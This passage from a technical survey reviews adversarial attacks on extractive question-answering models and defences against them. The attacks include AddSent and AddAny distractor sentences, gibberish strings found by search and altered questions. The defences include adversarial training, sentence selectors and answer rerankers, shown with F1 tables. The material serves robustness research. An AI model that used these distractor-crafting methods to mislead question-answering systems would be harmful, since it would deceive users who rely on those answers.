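| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining doubled the model's AddSent score and lowered its score on ordinary paragraphs by less than a point. But the gain shrank from 35.6 points on AddSent to 4.9 on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the distractor at the front and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The variant is no harder for a person, so the smaller gain shows how little the model had learned from retraining.

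Jia and Liang suspected that BiDAF had learned two shortcuts that don't involve comparing the distractor with the question. The distractor always came last in the altered training paragraphs, so the model could learn to ignore the last sentence. AddSent also uses the same fake answer for every question of a given type, so the model could learn never to give fake answers such as "Jeff Dean".

### Random places and varied answers

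AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so BiDAF's low score doesn't show which shortcut mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the effects of the two shortcuts and built training data that supports neither. They used the improved BiDAF with ELMo embeddings.

Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type, so if the correct answer is Prague, any other place that answers a training question can replace it. They added enough altered examples to make up 20% of the training data. For comparison, they trained a second reader with the same share of AddSent examples.

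| Training data (F1, 2018) | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Distractor in front | Distractor in a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse examples | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

For the reader trained on AddSent examples, moving the distractor to the front lowered F1 by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Position was therefore the more important shortcut. The diversely trained reader scored about the same on all four altered tests. It scored 2.6 points lower than the other reader on AddSent itself, the only test where both shortcuts work, and lost 1.2 points on ordinary SQuAD.

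The AddSent-trained reader probably learned a narrow rule, such as choosing the earlier sentence when two resemble the question. It can't have ignored the final sentence of every paragraph, because it lost less than a point on ordinary paragraphs, where the final sentence sometimes contains the answer. When the distractor was in a random position, 77% of that reader's errors were still spans from the distractor.

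### Why random placement gives no new clue

Take a paragraph of five sentences, and suppose the answer's position follows the shares that Ko and colleagues counted in SQuAD, from 32% in the first sentence to 14% in the fifth. A distractor can go into any of six gaps, including the two ends. If the answer is in sentence $x$, then $x$ of those gaps come before it, so a random insertion pushes the answer back one place with probability $x/6$. Let $X$ be the answer's position before the insertion and $X'$ its position afterwards. Then

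$$P(X'=k)=\left(1-\frac{k}{6}\right)P(X=k)+\frac{k-1}{6}\,P(X=k-1)$$

For the second sentence this gives $\frac{4}{6}\times 24\%+\frac{1}{6}\times 32\%\approx 21\%$.

| Sentence | Answer's position before | Distractor at the end | Distractor in a random place | Distractor in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% | 21% | 32% |
| 3 | 18% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 13% | 18% |
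| 5 | 14% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| 6 | – | 0% | 12% | 14% |

If the distractor always goes at the end, the last sentence of an altered paragraph never contains the answer. With random placement, any sentence can contain the answer, and in a six-sentence altered paragraph each sentence is equally likely to be the distractor. Real paragraphs vary in length, so Wang and Bansal counted the position of the answer sentence from both the front and the back of the SQuAD training paragraphs. Random insertion left both distributions almost unchanged.

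They also trained copies of the reader with the distractor in other fixed places.

| Place in training (F1, 2018) | Tested at the end | Tested in front |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

SQuAD paragraphs have five or six sentences on average, so the sixth sentence is often at or near the end. Wang and Bansal therefore expected training with the distractor in sixth place to help much more against distractors at the end than at the front, and training with it in third place to show only a slight difference between the two. The scores in the rows for the third and sixth sentences agree with both predictions.

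Varying the fake answers during training mattered less but still helped. A reader trained with randomly placed distractors and AddSent's fixed fake answers scored 77.37 when tested with the distractor in front, and 73.65 when the test's fake answers also changed. Training with varied fake answers raised these scores to 77.45 and 77.06.

### Synonyms, antonyms and the remaining errors

Distractors still lower the diversely trained reader's score by 6.5 points. Wang and Bansal attribute part of this drop to word vectors. Antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors don't clearly mark them as opposites.

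The remedy was to give the model two extra yes-or-no inputs for each word. For a word in the paragraph, one input indicates whether the question contains a synonym of it, according to WordNet, and the other whether the question contains an antonym. Words in the question get the same two inputs, based on the paragraph. In the ABC example, the antonym input for "foreign" in the distractor is "yes" because the question contains "domestic".

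| Reader and training (F1, 2018) | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| Ordinary training, with word features | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| AddSentDiverse training | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| AddSentDiverse training, with word features | 84.49 | 78.91 |

The features added about 2 points on AddSent with or without adversarial training, which doesn't support Wang and Bansal's conclusion that they improve robustness only in combination with it. Their effect did differ on ordinary SQuAD, where they recovered 1.0 of the 1.2 points lost through adversarial training. Even that gain may partly be chance, since Wang and Bansal report two AddSent scores, 76.95 and 76.33, for what appears to be the same AddSentDiverse training without features.

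The features also suit this test because AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet too. They would not mark a distractor based on a contrast that WordNet doesn't list.

Nearly two thirds of the final reader's errors on AddSent (88 cases) were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor. In another third (46 cases), the reader took its answer from the distractor. Most of these distractors either had a changed name, which the features don't cover, or were so badly formed that they did answer the question.

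### Training text generated by the reader

All of Wang and Bansal's test distractors came from AddSent's substitution rules, so the tests show robustness to new positions and new fake answers, but not to other kinds of misleading text. In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used such text to test AddSentDiverse training and compared it with a method that follows no fixed pattern.

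Their method uses the reader's own weaknesses to produce training examples:

1. Insert ten artificial word vectors between two sentences of a training paragraph. Each is a weighted average of the vectors of up to 200 real words.
2. Keep the reader fixed and adjust the weights until the inserted vectors mislead it.
3. Replace each artificial vector with the real word that has the largest weight.
4. Retrain the reader on the original data plus the paragraphs with the inserted words, then repeat with the new reader.

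Step 2 minimises

$$L=L_a+0.5\,L_c+R$$

where $L_a$ is low when the reader gives a high probability to a span inside the inserted text, and $L_c$ is low when it gives a low probability to the correct answer. The term $R$ makes the text either similar or dissimilar to the question and the key sentence, with the direction chosen at random for variety. Each round used 5% of the training data, and there were at most five rounds.

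The method produced gibberish. For a question about what was absent from the phlogiston theory of combustion (correct answer "Air"), it generated "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best burnt", and QANet answered "burnt".

Liu and colleagues used five altered tests: AddSent, AddAny, an extended AddAny with more kinds of words, a copy of the key sentence without its answer, and a negated version of the key sentence with a fake answer. In their example of negation, "I like this book" becomes "I do not like this movie".

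| Reader and added training data (F1, 2020) | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddAny | Extended AddAny | Key sentence without answer | Negated key sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| BERT-base, AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| BERT-base, generated text | 87.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| BERT-base, both | 87.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
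| QANet, none | 83.3 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| QANet, AddSentDiverse | 80.7 | 73.4 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| QANet, generated text | 82.1 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 79.3 |

AddSentDiverse training raised BERT's AddAny score by 37 points even though the training data contained no gibberish, possibly because AddAny's text is also full of words from the question. The gains on the last three tests were much smaller, between 2.5 and 8.4 points. For QANet, the same training helped only against AddSent and slightly lowered the other four scores, so whether robustness carries over depends on the model as well as the data.

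Liu and colleagues probably reused AddAny text found against older models, because the untrained BERT's score of 47.8 is far above the scores of readers tested on text found by searching against those same readers. Despite the AddAny gain, a new search against the retrained BERT might still find strings that mislead it.

Training on generated text raised BERT's AddSent score by only 7 points, compared with 30 for AddSentDiverse, but it helped more on the last three tests. Across the four readers tested (QANet, two sizes of BERT and ERNIE 2.0, another pretrained transformer), the average gain on those three was 4.7 points, against 1.7 for AddSentDiverse. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence of more general robustness, but most of the gain came from the extended AddAny, where it averaged 11.2 points. That test consists of random-looking words, like the generated training text. The average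 gains on the other two tests were only 0.9 points on the key sentence without its answer and 2.0 on the negated key sentence.

The extra training raised BERT-base's average over the five altered tests from 59.0 to 73.0. This gain depended most on the term that puts a wrong answer in the inserted text, without which the average reached only 64.1. Without the term that lowers the probability of the correct answer, the average was 70.9. Removing the similarity term lowered the average by 3.3 points.

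Different training texts protect against different attacks, so combining them is an obvious next step. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) searches for a good mixture automatically. It reports that models trained on SQuAD in this way improved on NewsQA and on German, Russian and Turkish questions without any training examples from those sources. The search did, however, use scores on development questions from those sources to choose the mixture.

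### Several distractors in one paragraph

Language models can now write distractors cheaply, without handwritten rules or crowdworkers. *Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write five distractors for every SQuAD question, following a few handmade examples. One example, for the question "What are the Siouan-speaking tribes?", was "The Iroquoian-speaking tribes are Cherokee."

Marcus discarded questions for which GPT-3.5 returned the wrong number of distractor sentences or included the correct answer in them, leaving 64,280 questions for training and 8,992 for testing. Marcus then trained six copies of ELECTRA-small, with zero to five distractors at the end of each paragraph.

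When the training data had no distractors, adding one to the end of a test paragraph lowered F1 from 83.9 to 29.3. This drop is probably too large to be entirely a reading failure. In 29 of 100 errors that Marcus checked, the distractor kept some of the question's nouns. One of these distractors compared committees in the Scottish Parliament to elephants in the African savannah, when the question asked how those committees compare with other systems. That sentence contradicts the correct answer, so the altered paragraph isn't a valid test.

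Training with one distractor per paragraph reproduced the 2017 failure almost exactly. The reader scored 84.2 with one distractor at the end, 34.4 with two, and 24.1 with one in front. With distractors in front, it did worse than the reader trained without distractors.

The models trained with four or five distractors did much better. They scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end of the context. They also scored above 70 with two to five at the start, although their training data had no distractors there. But they scored below 40 with a single distractor at the start, which Marcus could not explain.

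These readers may have learned to recognise groups of similar sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote all five distractors for a question in the same form, so they look more like one another than like the rest of the paragraph. A reader could then recognise two or more distractors in front by their similarity, and a single distractor at the end by its familiar position, but it would have neither clue for a single distractor in front. If so, the readers had replaced one shortcut with another. Training with a varying number of distractors in random places would remove both clues, but Marcus always put the training distractors at the end.

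AddSent's fixed distractor position and fake answers could also account for part of the improvement in the ELECTRA readers that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on AddSent examples.

### Altering the question instead

A model can also be trained to check details using altered questions, with the context unchanged. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) replaced names in questions so that the paragraph no longer answered them. BERT-large answered a SQuAD question about what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish attack with "San Mateo", at a probability of 98%. It gave the same answer at 99% when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question.

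Welbl and colleagues studied overstability, which they call undersensitivity. They searched for up to six replacements per question and counted a failure when BERT kept its answer with a higher probability than for the original question. They found a failure for 54.7% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions they tested, excluding those on which BERT abstained. In a sample of 100 failures, 84 of the new questions were well formed and either needed a different answer or had none.

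To train against this, they added altered questions with "no answer" as the correct response. With $\Omega$ for the ordinary examples and $\Omega'$ for the altered ones, training minimises

$$L(\Omega)+\lambda L(\Omega')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered examples. They tried two sources for $\Omega'$. One was random name replacements, and the other was replacements found by searching against the reader as it trained.

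| BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 (2020) | Failures found by search | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Random replacements | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Replacements found by search | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Training on random replacements gave more protection than training on searched ones, which may have fitted the model too closely to one kind of attack. The protection extended to names absent from training, for which the search found failures on 51.7% of questions after ordinary training and 20.7% after training on random replacements.

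Training on random replacements left the overall score unchanged, but it lowered F1 by about 5 points on answerable questions and raised it by about as much on unanswerable ones. The model evidently abstained more often.

Welbl and colleagues then tested a BERT-large trained on random replacements against distractor sentences, which were absent from its training. F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. These gains are small, but a fixed distractor position or fake answer cannot explain them, because the training data contained neither. However, altered questions and distractors can both require the model to notice that a name in the question differs from the one in the text.

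To test reliance on answer type, Welbl and colleagues trained BERT-base on paragraphs with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question, and tested it on paragraphs with several. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. Models trained on both kinds of paragraph scored between 78 and 82, so the altered questions closed only a quarter to a third of the gap.

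### Unanswerable questions as a defence

Since SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones, training on them might protect against distractors without any new data. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on SQuAD 1.1 with models trained on SQuAD 2.0. They tested both on answerable questions, with one AddOneSent-style distractor added to the paragraph.

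| Reader (F1 with a distractor, 2023) | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Models trained with unanswerable questions made more errors, but the added errors were mostly abstentions. The distractor made RoBERTa switch from a correct answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions after training on SQuAD 1.1, and on 8.0% after training on SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD 2.0 version switched from a correct answer to abstaining on another 20.5%. F1 gives no credit for either kind of error, although in many uses a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one.

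When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 beat those trained on SQuAD 1.1 by 5 to 7 points. Removing that option works only when every question is known to have an answer, which real users can't guarantee.

The advantage mostly carried over to new sources of text. On five other datasets, including NewsQA and TriviaQA, the forced SQuAD 2.0 readers averaged 42.3 F1 with a distractor, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 readers. Without a distractor, they scored slightly lower, 53.7 compared with 54.5. The exception was HotpotQA, where the SQuAD 2.0 readers scored lower both with and without a distractor. These tests changed the questions and paragraphs but kept the same kind of distractor.

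Tran and colleagues tested a different kind of distractor, made by turning the question into a statement with a false answer and putting "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice people typically leave "independent", the added sentence states that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The SQuAD 2.0 readers, which can abstain, fell to between 21 and 29 F1. They switched from a correct answer to abstaining on roughly 40% of questions.

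Tran and colleagues suggest that these models find the sentence that best matches the question, detect that it contradicts the question, and abstain without processing the rest of the paragraph. If so, training on SQuAD 2.0 taught them to check a sentence against the question but not to look for another if it doesn't fit.

### A new loss and second answers

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, tried to correct this with two changes to training. The first concerns the loss. BERT's usual loss for SQuAD 2.0 treats an unanswerable question as if its answer were a special marker at the start of the input. The new loss adds a separate yes-or-no decision for each token. For a token with start score $s$, it uses

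$$-y\log\sigma(s)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer starts there and 0 otherwise. End scores go through the same formula. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so training pushes correct positions above 0 and all others below it. The reader abstains when the best span's total score is negative. This gives scores the absolute meaning that Clark and Gardner had found missing from the softmax.

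The other change adds a second answer to about 20% of the answerable questions. Tran and Kretchmar found a plausible one by pairing each question with ten unrelated paragraphs, running ten trained reader models on them, and taking the most common prediction. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn that prediction into a statement, then inserted it at a random place in the context. Both the original and the inserted answer count as correct in training. For example, one question asks which resolution made genocide a prosecutable act in 1948. The original answer is the Genocide Convention, and the inserted sentence gives "Resolution 46/3".

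| Average of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 (F1 on answerable questions, 2024) | No distractor | AddOneSent | Negated distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| New loss only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

The protection against distractors came from the second answers, and the new loss gave none by itself. With the ordinary loss on SQuAD 1.1, where every question is answerable, the second answers also raised the average AddOneSent score from 66.7 to 73.8 and lowered the ordinary score by only 0.2 points. The new loss helped on unanswerable questions from another source, whose writers had not seen the paragraph, raising F1 from 47.3 to 61.7.

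It is odd that this works, because the training data rewards the reader for choosing a false answer in an inserted sentence. Tran and Kretchmar argue that datasets with one answer per question teach the reader to settle on one sentence that resembles the question without comparing it with others. When a question has two correct answers, training has to raise the scores of both. This may keep the original answer's score close to the distractor's, so that the changed name in the distractor can determine which one the reader chooses. Their experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation, that readers benefit from any training on paragraphs with two question-like sentences.

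The training data contained no negated distractors, so the rise from 29.7 to 62.0 is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond one kind of added sentence. Scores on ordinary answerable questions fell by 4.9 points, but a 5-point gain on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions offset this loss.

### Splitting and reordering

None of these training experiments tested the resulting readers on split, merged or reordered sentences. Every altered context in them is an original paragraph with something added, so the gains may not hold when the original sentences change.

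Random insertion slightly resembles reordering because it can separate two neighbouring sentences. In a five-sentence paragraph, however, one insertion breaks at most one of the four links between neighbours and moves the answer by at most one place, whereas a random shuffle breaks 3.2 links on average and can move the answer to any position.

The effect of splitting should depend on which rule the reader has learned. In the split version of the bridge example, the year 1931 and Ana Ruiz's name are in different sentences, and Paul Stern's rail bridge dates from 1958. A reader that rejects sentences with details that conflict with the question will reject the one about Paul Stern and can still choose "Ana Ruiz". A reader that rejects sentences that lack the question's details will also reject "Ana Ruiz designed it", which doesn't mention 1931. Both rules reject AddSent's distractors, so success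 on AddSent can't show which one a reader uses.

Models that can abstain may become more fragile. Two of the methods above lowered scores on ordinary answerable questions by about 5 points while raising them on unanswerable ones. In Sugawara and colleagues' shuffling test, the BERT-large model that could abstain also lost more on answerable questions than the one that could not. Training that reduces overstability may therefore increase oversensitivity, although the shuffling test compared only one kind of model and involved no distractor training.

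## Choosing or checking the sentence before extracting the answer

Some defences leave the training data alone and add a step to the pipeline. A selector runs before the reader and passes on only the sentences most likely to contain the answer, which can keep distractors from reaching the reader. A checker runs after the reader and compares its candidate answers, so it can reject a wrong one. The Single-Sentence Reader falls in between, since it runs the reader on every sentence and then picks one of the answers.

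### How many sentences a question needs

Selection can only work if a few sentences are usually enough to answer the question. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) checked this by hand for 50 random questions from the SQuAD development set. One sentence was enough for 45 of them, three needed two sentences, and one needed at least three. The last could not be answered from the paragraph because it required knowing that Charles Dickens was a Victorian author.

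Of the 49 answerable questions, 45 (92%) needed only one sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues' labels had suggested a slightly lower share, but the sample is too small to establish a difference, because the true share of questions needing more than one sentence could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. On TriviaQA, where documents average 488 sentences, one sentence was enough for 56% of questions and two were enough for another 28%.

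Min and colleagues also trained DCN+, a strong recurrent model of the time, on key sentences alone. It scored 85.1 F1, compared with 83.1 for a copy trained and tested on whole paragraphs. But it gave exact answers to only 93% of the questions that the whole-paragraph copy answered exactly. Ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of the other 7%. The rest are presumably questions whose key sentence depends on its neighbours.

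### A selector in front of the reader

The selector scores each sentence against the question separately. Let $d_i$ be the vector of the sentence's $i$-th word, $\tilde q$ a vector that summarises the question, and $W_2$ and $W_3$ learned weights. Then

$$h_i=d_i^{\top}W_2\,\tilde q,\qquad \text{score}=W_3^{\top}\max(h_1,\dots,h_n)$$

Each $h_i$ is a list of numbers describing how word $i$ relates to the question, and the maximum takes the highest value at each position in the list across all words in the sentence. The formula gives two scores, one for "answerable from this sentence" and one for "not answerable". It uses nothing from the other sentences of the paragraph.

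Min and colleagues started the selector from the weights of a reader trained on key sentences, which raised the share of questions for which it ranked the key sentence first from 85.8% to 90.0%. They also relabelled a key sentence as wrong if that reader couldn't get any part of the answer from it, which raised the share to 91.2%. TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, reached 81.2%.

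The two highest-scoring sentences included the key sentence for 97.2% of questions. Keeping every sentence above a score threshold raised this to 99.3%, with an average of 1.9 sentences. This method normalises scores across the sentences of a paragraph, much as Clark and Gardner normalised them across paragraphs.

For the distractor tests, the selector passed on only its top sentence. S-Reader in the table is a simpler and faster reader than DCN+.

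| Reader and input (F1, 2018) | Ordinary SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+, whole paragraph | 83.1 | 63.5 | 52.6 |
| DCN+, selected sentence | 79.2 | 67.5 | 59.7 |
| DCN+, key sentence | 85.1 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| S-Reader, whole paragraph | 79.9 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| S-Reader, selected sentence | 78.7 | 66.5 | 58.5 |
| S-Reader, key sentence | 84.3 | 82.9 | 82.5 |

Selection helped, for example, with the question "Who was the mayor of San Francisco during Super Bowl 50?" The paragraph contains the phrase "San Francisco mayor Ed Lee", and the distractor was "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Diego Diego during Champ Bowl 40." DCN+ answered "Jeff Dean" when given the whole paragraph. The selector chose the sentence about Ed Lee, and the answer was then correct.

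On AddSent, sentence selection raised DCN+'s score by 7.1 points and S-Reader's by 0.8. The key-sentence rows show what a perfect selector would achieve, although Min and colleagues needed the correct answer to pick those sentences.

Comparing the selected-sentence and key-sentence rows gives a rough estimate of how often the selector chose the wrong sentence. If a reader gets its usual score from the key sentence and nothing from any other, the selector must have chosen correctly for $59.7/84.2\approx 71\%$ of AddSent questions based on DCN+'s scores, and $58.5/82.5\approx 71\%$ based on S-Reader's. The same calculation for ordinary SQuAD gives 93%, close to the selector's measured accuracy of 91.2%, so the method seems sound. A distractor therefore raised the selector's error rate from under 10% to nearly 30%.

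The two estimates agree because both readers depended on the same selector, which had become the main limit on accuracy. DCN+ was the better reader by 3 points on ordinary paragraphs, but even a better reader can't find an answer that the selector has removed. The selector also shares its encoder design with S-Reader and starts from weights trained for it, so it probably favors many of the same wrong sentences. That would explain why S-Reader gained so little.

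S-Reader with sentence selection beat Mnemonic Reader, the best earlier system on AddSent, by 11.9 points. But S-Reader already led by 11.1 points without selection, so the selector added only 0.8. For DCN+, selection accounted for about half of a 13-point lead.

The case for selecting sentences first is stronger in long documents, which already contain plenty of misleading text. In a version of SQuAD where the system has to search all of Wikipedia, Min and colleagues compared giving the model about 124 sentences with giving it about 11 selected ones. The answer's words appeared in the longer text for 76.9% of questions and in the shorter text for only 64.0%, but the model still scored higher with the shorter text, 42.5 F1 against 41.0.

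### Selection against gibberish

Ren, Du and Wang (2018), in *Tackling Adversarial Examples in QA via Answer Sentence Selection*, put a selector in front of BiDAF and tested it on AddAny's ten-word strings. The selector combines word vectors up the parse trees of each sentence and the question, then estimates the probability that the sentence contains the answer. They trained it on 90,000 question-sentence pairs from ordinary SQuAD, in half of which the sentence contained the answer. Drawing the right and wrong sentences from the same paragraph worked slightly better than drawing them independently.

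BiDAF's F1 rose from 4.8 to 52.3. In 1,000 paragraphs, the selector chose the answer sentence 657 times and the AddAny string 141 times. In the other 202, it chose an ordinary sentence without the answer.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the strings came from a search against BiDAF alone. When Jia and Liang tested readers with no defence on strings found against a different reader, those readers averaged about the same score as the new pipeline. A fair test would rerun the search against the selector and BiDAF together. Ren and colleagues also report no score on ordinary paragraphs, and they describe AddSent as unsolved.

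### Reranking answers by shared names

A checker has the advantage that the reader still receives the whole paragraph. Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, built a very simple one, called MAARS, which works with any reader that gives probabilities for spans and requires no retraining:

1. Take the reader's ten highest-scoring spans and find the sentence that contains each.
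2. Mark the names in the question and in those sentences with a separate program.
3. Count the words that occur both in the question's names and in each sentence's names.
4. Return the span whose sentence has the highest count. If there is a tie, keep the reader's own order.

This rule can help with the question about the mayor of San Francisco, which contains the names "San Francisco" and "Super Bowl 50". The sentence about Ed Lee shares "San" and "Francisco" with the question, so it scores 2. The distractor shares only "Bowl" and scores 1. The rule therefore returns "Ed Lee" even if the reader ranked "Jeff Dean" higher. But if the distractor had mentioned San Diego instead of "Diego Diego", both sentences would have scored 2 and the reader's ranking would have decided the answer.

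Majumder and colleagues also give an example where the rule picks the wrong sentence. The question is how long the fighting lasted in the Seven Years' War. The correct answer, "six years", is in a sentence about the fighting in mainland North America, from the Battle of Jumonville Glen to the capture of Montreal. That sentence contains several names, but none from the question, so it scores 0. The rule instead takes the answer from "The entire international conflict is known as the Seven Years' War", which scores 3 because it shares "Seven", "Years" and "War" with the question.

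| Reader (F1, 2021) | Ordinary paragraphs | AddSent, altered paragraphs only | AddOneSent, altered paragraphs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.4 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| BERT-base with MAARS | 80.2 | 61.2 | 71.3 |
| BiDAF | 72.4 | 21.4 | – |
| BiDAF with MAARS | 72.3 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

The AddSent scores are lower than most others for BERT because they leave out the 213 of 1,000 questions for which AddSent produced no distractor.

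BERT gained 20.3 points on the altered paragraphs and lost 9.2 on ordinary ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common distractors are. If a share $p$ of paragraphs contains one, the rule pays off when

$$20.3\,p>9.2\,(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above 31%. With AddOneSent's gain of 16.7 points, the threshold is 36%. Few real collections contain a near copy of the question in a third of their paragraphs, so for ordinary use the rule would make BERT worse.

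BiDAF gained more and lost almost nothing. Majumder and colleagues suggest that BiDAF already relies more on matching words, so the rule rarely overturns its correct answers. This gives reason to expect that the rule would overturn more correct answers from better readers, which correctly answer more of the questions that a count of names would get wrong.

They mainly argue that a high AddSent score can't establish that a more complicated method compares meanings, because a rule as crude as counting shared names also does well. The rule works because AddSent nearly always changes a name when the question has one. It beat a trained network for matching sentence structure, which raised BiDAF's AddSent score by only 1.4 points.

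A distractor that keeps the names in the question would defeat this rule. For example, the invented sentence "Jeff Dean was the deputy mayor of San Francisco during Super Bowl 50" doesn't contradict the paragraph but shares every name in the question, so the rule would choose "Jeff Dean" even if the reader had correctly scored "Ed Lee" higher.

MAARS also made little difference against universal triggers. BiDAF's F1 rose by 5.3 points on "where" questions and by less than 2 on "who" and "when" questions, and fell slightly on "why" questions.

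A trained checker could use more than names. *Actor-Critic Network for Q&A in an Adversarial Environment* (2022) trains a critic to recognise misleading answer spans. The paper creates false examples by replacing random parts of correct spans with words from the question, and proposes more careful substitutions as the next step. Majumder and colleagues doubt that training alone would help, since a learned reranker could learn the same shortcuts as the reader it checks.

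### A training penalty for answers that ignore the context

*QAInfomax* has a similar aim, to make the answer depend on more of the text, but it changes the training loss instead of adding a step to the pipeline. During training, a small scoring function learns to tell whether two vectors come from the same example. One part of the new loss pairs a word of the answer with the rest of the answer and the five words on either side. Another pairs a summary of the answer with every other word in the question and paragraph. Both parts are lower when the reader's vectors for the answer carry information about the surrounding text.

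With this loss, BERT-base rose from 51.0 to 54.5 F1 on AddSent and from 63.4 to 64.9 on AddOneSent, while its ordinary SQuAD score stayed the same. Training was 28% slower. These scores are the best of at least three runs, which tends to exaggerate small gains. When Majumder and colleagues trained the model themselves, it improved by 0.9 points on AddSent's altered paragraphs. A 3.5-point gain over all questions would be about 4.4 points on those paragraphs alone, so they did not reproduce most of the reported gain.

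### Matching the question part by part

Chen and Durrett's model begins by turning the question and the context into graphs. Each verb has a link to its subject, objects and other attached phrases, and phrases that refer to the same thing have links across sentences. The model then aligns each question part with a part of the context. Write $a_i$ for the context part aligned with question part $q_i$, and $S$ for a match score computed from BERT's vectors. The model looks for the alignment with the highest total:

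$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i S(q_i,c_{a_i})$$

Parts that are neighbours in the question's graph must align with parts at most three links apart in the context's graph. This stops the model from aligning a name in the question with one sentence and the question's verb with an unrelated one. An ordinary BERT reader then extracts the answer from the sentence that contains the part aligned with the question word.

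| F1 (2020) | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent, all | AddSent, altered only | AddOneSent, all | AddOneSent, altered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.8 | 61.8 | 39.2 | 70.4 | 52.6 |
| Sub-part alignment | 84.7 | 65.8 | 47.1 | 72.8 | 60.1 |

The improvement on altered paragraphs is less than half of MAARS's, but the loss on ordinary ones is 3 points instead of 9. The model also generalized to text unlike its training data. Trained only on SQuAD, it scored 38.4 on questions about school textbooks, compared with 25.3 for BERT. On three other sources, the two were within about 2 points of each other.

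Because the alignment is explicit, a user can add rules when the model runs, without retraining. Take the question of what day Super Bowl 50 was played on, with a distractor that dates the "Champ Bowl" to August 18, 1991. Suppose the alignments have these invented scores:

| Part of the question | Match in the original text | Match in the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| "played" | 9 | 12 |
| "what day" | 8 | 11 |
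| "Super Bowl 50" | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 26 |

The model chooses the distractor because two strong matches outweigh one bad one. One of the two remedies Chen and Durrett tried is a hard constraint that lets a question part containing a name align only with text parts containing the same name. "Super Bowl 50" then can't align with "Champ Bowl", so the model chooses the original text.

The softer remedy measures the worst match. It takes the highest score of any possible pair, here 12, and subtracts the lowest score in the chosen alignment, here 3. If the gap of 9 is above a set threshold, the model abstains. (The printed formula takes the smallest gap instead of the largest, which would measure the best match, but the description makes the intention clear.)

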